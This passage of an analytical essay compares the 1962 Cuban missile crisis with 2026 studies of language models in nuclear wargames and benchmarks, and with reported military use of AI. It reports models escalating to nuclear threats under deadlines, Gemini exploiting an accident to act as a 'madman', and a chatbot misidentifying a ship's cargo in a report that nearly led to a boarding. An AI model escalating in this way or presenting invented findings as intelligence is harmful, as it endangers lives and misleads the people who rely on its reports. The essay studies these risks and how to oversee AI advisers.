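A simpler explanation is that a model following its briefing had little reason to concede. Under the game's rules, the side that had escalated further each turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side that conceded therefore lost territory automatically. In several scenarios, the players were also told that backing down would lose them their allies or invite challenges around the world.

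Kennedy's advisers had told him much the same about NATO, and he conceded anyway. But he could make a kind of concession that Payne's ladder does not include. Its eight rungs run from gestures of restraint to surrender with reparations, and the closest to a bargain is stopping fighting and proposing a ceasefire. A player could not make a private promise on condition that the other side acted first and kept it secret. Rusk's assurance was a promise of this kind, and it is hard to see how any model could have offered one in this game. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would suggest if they could write their own proposals.

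The effect of deadlines is more worrying. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of those ended well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other models. In a typical game it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically escalated to threats against cities or beyond. Opponents that had predicted restraint were unprepared.

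Payne admits he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In one scenario with a deadline, for example, each side is told that whoever strikes first will probably survive. But a planner in 1962 would also have faced a deadline mixed with other pressures. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs were pressing Kennedy for a strike by Monday, a pilot had died, and more missiles were becoming ready each day. Kennedy used the remaining time to offer the trade, while GPT-5.2 treated a deadline as a reason to escalate before it lost.

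The games also included accidents, which raised a player's nuclear move one to three steps higher than intended. The opponent was not told that the move was a mistake. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had raised its move from a lower step. Kennedy's advisers had a similar problem when they mistook a local officer's decision to shoot down the U-2 for an escalation by Moscow. The models sometimes tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one of them, Gemini decided to use its new reputation as a madman.

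### The same question five times

It is hard to explain a model's behavior in a game because so many things can go wrong. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked models single questions many times. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They drew on research about real crises but rewrote each situation so that it no longer described a particular crisis, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

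The researchers then varied which real country had to make the decision and gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers but recommended threatening to use them much more often. Together, the two options ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. These figures are far lower than Payne's, even though GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. In the benchmark, a model makes one recommendation, while a game lasts many turns and rewards whoever escalates further, so we can't infer from either study how often a model would favour nuclear weapons in general.

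The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Bundy also moved from a limited strike to no action and back to a strike in four days, but he could say what had changed his mind, whereas a model that answers the same question afresh has learned nothing between answers.

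Which country was deciding affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the deciding state was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since countries do have different nuclear policies. To test the wording, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but made no clear difference for the other five models.

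They also tested the models' willingness to cooperate in 25 scenarios about agreements to limit nuclear weapons. GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in more than half of their answers. Gemini had recommended no escalation more often than any other model, so a model that avoids force in a crisis may still be reluctant to make a deal.

In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues added the choice "None of the above" and let the models describe an alternative. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms control proposals were for conditional cooperation. The two specialists could usually match a model's own proposal to one of the listed options, which suggests that the list had not badly distorted the main results. But this matching leaves out the conditions. On the benchmark's list, the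 blockade would have to count as a threat or use of conventional force, and the secret assurance would probably count as no escalation. A planner that offered Kennedy only those labels would have left out what made the two options acceptable to him.

### The Taiwan game

George Mason University ran a game in December 2023 that came closer to the work of the ExComm. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two American crisis committees handled the same confrontation with China, set in 2026. In the scenario, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stop other ships from reaching it. People made up one committee, and the language model GPT-4 played every member of the other. University staff played China and responded to each committee separately, turn by turn.

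The human team was more confrontational than GPT-4. It threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed wider sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. It used diplomacy mainly to set limits for China. GPT-4 mostly reacted to what China did, and proposed high-level talks to reduce tension. The Chinese team eventually backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two island groups held by Taiwan, to prepare for an invasion.

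During the game, the human team shifted its attention from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns. GPT-4 largely kept its initial priorities, although late in the game it responded to a Chinese military build-up by signalling that it might escalate. Jaffer and Jones could not explain why its priorities stayed so constant, and asked whether it could have changed them without a prompt. Nobody prompted it to change them during the game. The organisers did not repeat questions that GPT-4 had failed to answer, because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

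The human team also decided that Kinmen and Matsu could not be defended and that it would not use force to hold them. This somewhat resembles Kennedy's decision about the Jupiters, because both groups gave up something they expected to lose anyway and concentrated on what mattered more. But Kennedy gave up the Jupiters to avoid an attack, while the human team became more aggressive elsewhere. The ability to change priorities does not make a group more peaceful, so a planner with that ability could push leaders toward either restraint or aggression.

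GPT-4 did better at producing options. Each turn, it offered a broad list that included plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and answering Chinese propaganda, which the human team had not considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them.

This was one game with one model, which is now very old by the field's standards. Americans played the Chinese team and heard some of the human team's discussions, so they may have backed down partly because they knew how determined their opponents were. GPT-4 received generic roles with no personal histories, and a committee made up of one model has less to disagree about than a group of people. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that confrontation works better than restraint. The contrast in priorities is more interesting, but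 testing it would require repeating the game with current models and having someone ask the AI every few turns whether its priorities still make sense.

### Where aims and options could change

Few of these experiments allow the kind of revision that took place in October 1962. The table shows what each design allowed.

| Experiment | Could new options appear? | Could aims change? |
|---|---|---|
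| Students' lists of aims | The study had no options | Yes, when people read the master list |
| 60-run replay of 1962 | Yes, the model proposed the moves | No, each side's objectives came first |
| Scripted replay of 1962 | Yes, within a storyline | By design, but the scores compare only actions and outcomes |
| Fourteen-day games | No, 27 fixed actions | Only if the researchers changed the instructions |
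| 21 nuclear crisis games | No, 30 fixed options | A model could rethink its aims, but the rules for winning stayed the same |
| Nuclear benchmark | Only in the "None of the above" check | No, each question stood alone |
| Taiwan game | Yes | Yes, and the human team's priorities did |

In most of the simulations the model was the leader, so there was no separate person in Kennedy's role whose aims it could discover it had misunderstood. In the benchmark it advised a state, but it could not ask for more information or make a second proposal. None of the experiments measured whether a model notices that an option has put somebody's aim in doubt, raises this with the person who can change the aim, and accepts the answer. They also did not test whether it notices when that person's aim shifts during a long exchange.

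Researchers could build such a test from the students' lists. People facing a real decision would list their aims before and after discussing their options with a language model. A second group would spend the same time reading a master list instead, and a third would simply think. If the first group added aims that the other two did not, the options had probably brought them out. Some months later, once everyone had lived with their decision, the researchers could ask them which of their two lists they would rather have used.

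## An AI adviser in 1962: published arguments and military use of AI in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Berkoff (1997) imagined an AI advising Kennedy. Others have since used the missile crisis to argue that AI would have started a war, made little difference or helped. None of them could test an AI in the actual crisis, so we have to judge their arguments by how well they fit the historical record. In 2026 we can also look at how American forces use AI.

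### Berkoff's imagined assistant

In his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Berkoff, a US Army major, examined several decisions from the crisis. He listed the mental habits that might have distorted each one and worked out what software that could reason, learn and run simulations would have contributed. He did not build or run a program. The software assistant he describes would gather information, set out options with their risks, simulate the opponent and argue against its user's beliefs.

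Berkoff took his standard for a good decision partly from the political scientist Alexander George, who thought leaders should examine their first objectives and reformulate them if necessary. Berkoff expected the assistant to check a policy against the chosen objectives and to warn the user when new information meant they had to change. But in October 1962 objectives often changed without new information, and an assistant that waited for it would have missed two such changes. McNamara restated the aim on the first evening after seeing the same photographs as everyone else, and Ball and McCone came to support the trade without learning anything new about Turkey.

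Berkoff first examined Kennedy's conclusion that "the missiles must go". He thought Kennedy had reached it in haste, partly because he took Khrushchev's lie personally and believed Khrushchev would not negotiate. In his account, the assistant would have simulated the demand and shown that it backed Khrushchev into a corner. It would also have explained Moscow's view of the situation and suggested something less confrontational, such as stern diplomacy and publicly exposing the secret deployment.

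Berkoff was right that the group needed help understanding Khrushchev. A good account of Khrushchev's fear for Cuba might have led them to offer a no-invasion pledge before he asked for one. But the danger came from the air strike Kennedy first had in mind, and later from the hunt for submarines and the shooting at American planes. It did not come from the demand to remove the missiles, which Khrushchev was willing to meet by 25 October. Berkoff's assistant would have questioned that demand, but it would have helped more by separating the demand from the bombing. Early exposure would also have deprived the group of the secret week in which it developed the blockade.

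Berkoff thought Kennedy was willing to give up the Jupiters whatever the ExComm recommended, despite the danger to American prestige and his own re-election. In Berkoff's account, the assistant would have profiled how Khrushchev made decisions and looked for weaknesses to exploit, so Kennedy might have found a settlement that left the Jupiters in place. Berkoff also wrote that AI would have made a negligible difference on one point, because Kennedy was not going to the brink of nuclear war over obsolete missiles. Elsewhere he had the assistant recommend removing the Jupiters earlier.

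The Presidium's notes of 25 October suggest that a settlement that left out the Jupiters was possible. Thompson guessed this without AI, but by then Khrushchev had publicly asked for more and the Joint Chiefs wanted to attack within two days. Advice to remove the Jupiters earlier would not have been new either, since Kennedy had installed them in 1961 against similar advice. Secrecy protected his prestige in the end, but Berkoff's account of how AI would have changed this decision does not include it.

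The main objection to the thesis is that Berkoff wrote the assistant's advice himself, knowing how the crisis had ended. A real system in 1962 would have worked from the same low estimate of Soviet troops as everyone else, with no sign of short-range nuclear warheads. If Kennedy had asked it to simulate an invasion, it would have made the same mistake as his generals, perhaps with figures that looked more precise.

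### Would a machine have chosen war?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* imagines a much worse AI system, trained on the doctrine of the time and trusted with the decision to attack. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out warheads in Cuba. A "cautious" system would therefore have destroyed the missiles before they were ready. According to Brookings, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, and only the President, who had been through combat and the Bay of Pigs, disagreed.

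Brookings is wrong to give Kennedy sole credit for restraint that he partly learned from his advisers. McNamara described a blockade while Kennedy was still defending a limited strike, and by Thursday night most of the group preferred a blockade.

The claim fits the Joint Chiefs much better, and a system trained on military plans might well have agreed with them. McNamara drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty about warheads because he thought a surviving crew might fire one, and doctrine did not establish which side was being cautious.

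The best reply to Brookings is that nobody would have to train a planner on doctrine alone. By 1962 the training data could also have included the records of the war crimes trials after Pearl Harbor, the history of Berlin and Thompson's reports from Moscow. Brookings concedes that very good AI might have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people would have. But broader training doesn't guarantee restraint. The language models in Payne's nuclear games were trained on far more than doctrine, and none of them chose a concession.

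Brookings mainly objects to letting a machine decide, which an adviser would not do. But its conclusion is still useful for a planner. It argues that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear-capable weapons. The air strike considered in October 1962 would have been such an attack, so a ban that covered only nuclear launches would have allowed a machine to order it.

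### The crisis at machine speed

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, wanted to know what the missile crisis would look like "at machine speed". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised a fictional country, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The organisers split the players at random into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government.

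In the first round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Purple State then attacked and attacked again, because the organisers had scripted it to escalate. The organisers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' first choices. Players in both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis and wanted to talk to the rival's human leaders. CSIS concludes that AI poses no risks on its own, and that the danger probably lies in how people interact with it during a crisis.

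With only 29 players, a real difference between the groups could easily have gone unnoticed. A more basic problem is that neither group had an AI adviser, so the exercise did not test how people respond when a machine recommends a strike. The players only read an intelligence estimate about a rival's AI. The exercise therefore tested whether experienced people panic when they don't know what machines their rival has, and in the first round they did not.

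The design also left out most of what the ExComm did in its first week. The organisers approved the list of options in advance and gave both groups the same objectives: to deter Purple State and limit the risk of a wider war. Nobody could invent an option like Thompson's blockade or question Green State's aims.

CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on the past would rarely predict war, because wars are rare and an adversary's unusual movements usually mean something else. This is a fair answer to the fear that software will treat every radar track as an attack. But a low average risk is a poor guide in an exceptional crisis. Kennedy thought the chance of war in October 1962 was at least one in three, and a reassuring estimate based on the average for all disputes would not have helped him.

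Kennedy kept trying to slow the crisis down in 1962. He moved the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and he held off on retaliating for the downed U-2. An AI planner would have been useful if it had helped him find such ways to delay. If both sides had used AI to respond to each other faster, Khrushchev might not have had the days he needed to change his mind.

### AI as a complement to judgement

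Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler make a more hopeful case in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*. Their policy brief on the benefits AI might bring to a nuclear crisis appears in ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025). According to Scimex's summary of the article, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, AI can analyse data, offer an unemotional perspective and help leaders work out an opponent's possible motives. But it cannot feel fear or trust, so people should keep control and use it to complement their own judgement.

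This fits the ExComm's needs better than the other proposals. On Saturday 27 October the advisers made several guesses about why Khrushchev had changed his terms, but dropped each one as the talk moved on. A planner could have kept all the guesses in front of them, with the evidence for each and what they ought to do if it were true. One of the more useful entries would have been Thompson's guess that Khrushchev was trying to get a little more.

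Holmes and Wheeler's point about emotion seems weaker. A planner could predict that a frightened man wants a way out without feeling fear itself, just as Thompson could describe Khrushchev's feelings without sharing them. It could also ask, without having a conscience, whether the United States should launch a surprise attack, but it would need to recognise that the question mattered to the people in the room.

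A tougher objection is that a tired official may accept whatever the screen shows, even if the designers hope the system will be a "complement". The Soufan Center (2026) calls this tendency to defer to machines, known as automation bias, well documented. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system that gives individuals a suspicion score. An operator had to review each case before a strike, but reporting from Gaza describes only minimal checks.

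### Accurate information and a bad menu

Slovic and Lin (2026) develop this objection in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 2 October. They argue that today's AI could lead to nuclear war even if people were nominally in charge and everything it reported were true. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, but a worried official misreads the movement. Kennedy's advisers made a similar mistake about the U-2. They knew that a missile had brought it down, but wrongly believed that Moscow had ordered the shot.

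Their main evidence is a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants imagined that the United States could win a ground war with Iran, or end it sooner and without further American deaths by a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

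The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because a strike that killed 100,000 people looked moderate next to one that killed two million.

The air strike planning of 1962 may show the same effect. Kennedy first settled on the smallest of three attacks. The next day, the Joint Staff's plans ranged from 52 sorties to 2,002, which made the smallest look restrained. We can't show that the comparison persuaded him, since he gave other reasons for preferring a small strike. But any planner that produces ten versions of an attack and one of a negotiation has already influenced the choice, even if its casualty figures are accurate.

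The people in the survey, however, answered alone, with nothing at stake and nobody to contradict them, while Kennedy had Ball and Thompson to challenge him. The experiment also suggests a partial remedy, because comparing options greatly reduced support for the worst one. A planner could show options in different combinations and include some that kill no one in every list. Slovic and Lin would still want institutions that restrain leaders, since they don't think better information is enough. The record gives them some support, because Kennedy had reasonably good information about the missiles on the first morning and his first thought was still to bomb them.

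### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, a few weeks before that essay appeared, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article disclosed that a false intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

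Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had produced the claim, and halted the operation.

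People caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* explains why they looked again, so it may have been a routine check or one person's doubt. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching them. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

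Kennedy had worried about boarding a ship and finding baby food. The analysts who had studied the photographs briefed him in person and told him what they did not know, a protection that the commanders in 2026 lacked. The 2026 report looked like any other, so its readers had no reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. An AI planner in the Cabinet Room would have had to show which statements came from a photograph, which from a person and which from its own inference.

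### What American forces use AI for

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The system now gathers data from many sources and recommends combat moves. In late 2024 it was integrated with Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Air Force Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

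Much of this is work that people did by hand in 1962.

| Reported use of AI in 2026 | Who did the nearest equivalent in 1962 |
|---|---|
| Combining satellite, drone, radar and signals data to classify targets | Lundahl's photo analysts |
| Ranking targets, recommending weapons and assembling strike packages | The Joint Staff and Sweeney's air planners |
| Drafting a legal justification for each strike | Meeker and Katzenbach, for the blockade |
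| Answering an analyst's questions and formatting the report | Intelligence staff who prepared the briefings |

The Pentagon wants to expand its use of AI. Schuler reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo that promises leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses government documents and contracts to argue that AI is also becoming part of plans to disable an enemy's nuclear missiles before launch, the modern version of the choice Kennedy faced on the first morning of the crisis.

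None of these reports describes a system that helps a president decide whether to attack or what an attack should achieve. Campaign planning comes closest, but a campaign plan normally starts from an objective set by someone else. The tools would have helped the Joint Staff most, which took a night to count sorties for its five categories. Maven could presumably have counted them in minutes. But the strike grew because each target gave the planners a reason to add another, and faster software would have let them add targets more quickly.

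Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much the tools contribute to mistakes. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, uses the strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who say that people were at fault. Both could be partly right if people failed to check old or faulty data before a fast system used it, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

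### Access: who may tell the machine

A planner taking part in the last days of the crisis would have needed to know about the trade. At most nine men, not including Taylor, knew of the assurance that night.

If the planner had served the whole ExComm, it would have planned for Monday's air strike, as Taylor did, without being told that Robert Kennedy had just offered the Soviets what they asked for. Its estimate of Khrushchev's next move would therefore have been wrong. If it had been in the Oval Office, it would have had to give the rest of the ExComm sound advice while hiding the most important fact from them. Robert Kennedy had this problem when he came back to the Cabinet Room and argued for waiting a day before raising a trade with NATO, without giving his main reason.

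That is difficult to do without revealing the secret. If the planner had recommended consulting the allies about Turkey all afternoon and then stopped at nine o'clock, an attentive listener would have wondered why. One answer is to run separate copies, each with access only to the information its user has. This protects the secret, but copies outside the small group would keep producing plans the President knew were out of date. Kennedy accepted that drawback with his human advisers, so he might have accepted it with machines.

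Kennedy chose by name who would know about the trade, partly according to whether he trusted them to accept the idea and keep quiet about it. He left out Taylor, the country's senior military officer, who could see its most secret war plans. The Pentagon's memo promises AI models "at all classification levels", but security clearances would not have limited knowledge of the trade to the people Kennedy chose. A planner would have needed access rules that Kennedy could change in a minute, for one subject, without asking a technician.

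Berkoff, by contrast, proposed spreading AI throughout the government because he thought it would become a political weapon if one side controlled it. He thought that using it in groups would give everyone equal input and counter any attempt to withhold unwelcome information. This would have helped in the first week, when the ExComm gained from hearing Ball and Thompson, but it would have exposed the secret missile trade on the night of 27 October.

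### Records: what the system keeps

Robert Kennedy returned Khrushchev's letter on the Jupiters because he feared that it might become public one day. The President could also leave his tape recorder off, and no recording of the Oval Office meeting survives. Software normally records users' questions and its answers. If the President had asked an AI planner how to give up the Jupiters without NATO finding out, a record of the question alone would have been more damaging than the letter.

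Kennedy would probably not have asked. The planner would then have had no part in the trade, and its logs would have contained no sign that he considered one. Secret records can therefore distort the advice as well as threaten the person who receives it. Berkoff saw exposure as an advantage. He wrote that AI could expose a leader who made a poor choice and press him to justify it, which would reduce the influence of politics. But Berkoff also wrote that the trade endangered Kennedy's prestige and re-election. Having to defend it on the record might have pushed Kennedy towards the choice that was easiest to defend, which in October 1962 was often the tougher one.

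There are also strong reasons to keep the logs. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they could trace the report back to a chatbot. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be traceable. A planner that could erase its reasoning would be hard to trust in a war, and a president could use the same feature to hide a blunder or a crime. Secrecy did harm in 1962 too, because it misled the public and many scholars for years about how the crisis had ended.

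A compromise could follow the example of Kennedy's tapes, which almost nobody knew about and which archivists released only long after the danger had passed. A planner's logs could be sealed until an independent body opened them after a fixed time or in an official inquiry. But a president might not trust the seal. Kennedy did not trust that Khrushchev's letter would stay secret, even though both governments wanted it to.

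### Authority: whose aims, and who can change them

On 27 October an order to "serve the ExComm" would have been ambiguous, because Kennedy and most of his advisers disagreed about which of Khrushchev's letters to answer. A planner working for the majority would have drafted their reply and looked for arguments to persuade Kennedy. One working for Kennedy would have looked for a way to give up the Jupiters without harming NATO, which he had been asking for since the morning.

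The President has the legal authority to decide, so the planner should have taken its aims from him. It should also have presented his advisers' objections at full strength, including the ones he did not want to hear. On the first Tuesday, Kennedy wanted to bomb the missile sites and needed people who would contradict him. A planner that followed his stated wishes too closely would have done badly that day. Berkoff's version leans too far towards the President. It would have profiled each adviser, predicted what the group would recommend, and let Kennedy check that its work stayed in line with his objectives, and advisers who knew this might have told him less.

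The Joint Chiefs would have wanted a planner too. Taylor wanted to eliminate every weapon in Cuba that could strike the United States, so his planner would have kept adding targets while the President's would have been used to limit them. Even if both had worked perfectly, someone would have had to notice that they were serving different aims, and the figures that reached the Cabinet Room would not have shown this.

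A president also needs to know who can alter the system, which is the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models endangered security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

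The government still relied on the model during the dispute. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of announcing that the government would stop using them. A president in a crisis may not have time to replace an AI planner, even if he objects to the company that made it.

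Both sides of the dispute have a point that applies to 1962. If a supplier had built in a refusal to plan surprise attacks, the effect would have resembled Ball's objection, except that Kennedy could question Ball and overrule him. A president should know about a company's rule before the planner declines to answer. But if the government had full control, it would still have to decide who within it could write the planner's instructions. Those instructions can change the planner's advice, and Elbaum and Panter needed fewer than 50 words to make a model far less warlike. An officer who thought the President was being weak could add an equally short instruction to make the planner more warlike.

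Kennedy had trouble making sure that even people followed his orders. It is not certain that the Navy moved the blockade line as he had ordered, though he could at least have asked for the ships' positions. To check an AI planner, he would have needed someone he trusted who could read its instructions, compare them with his own and tell him that night if they differed.
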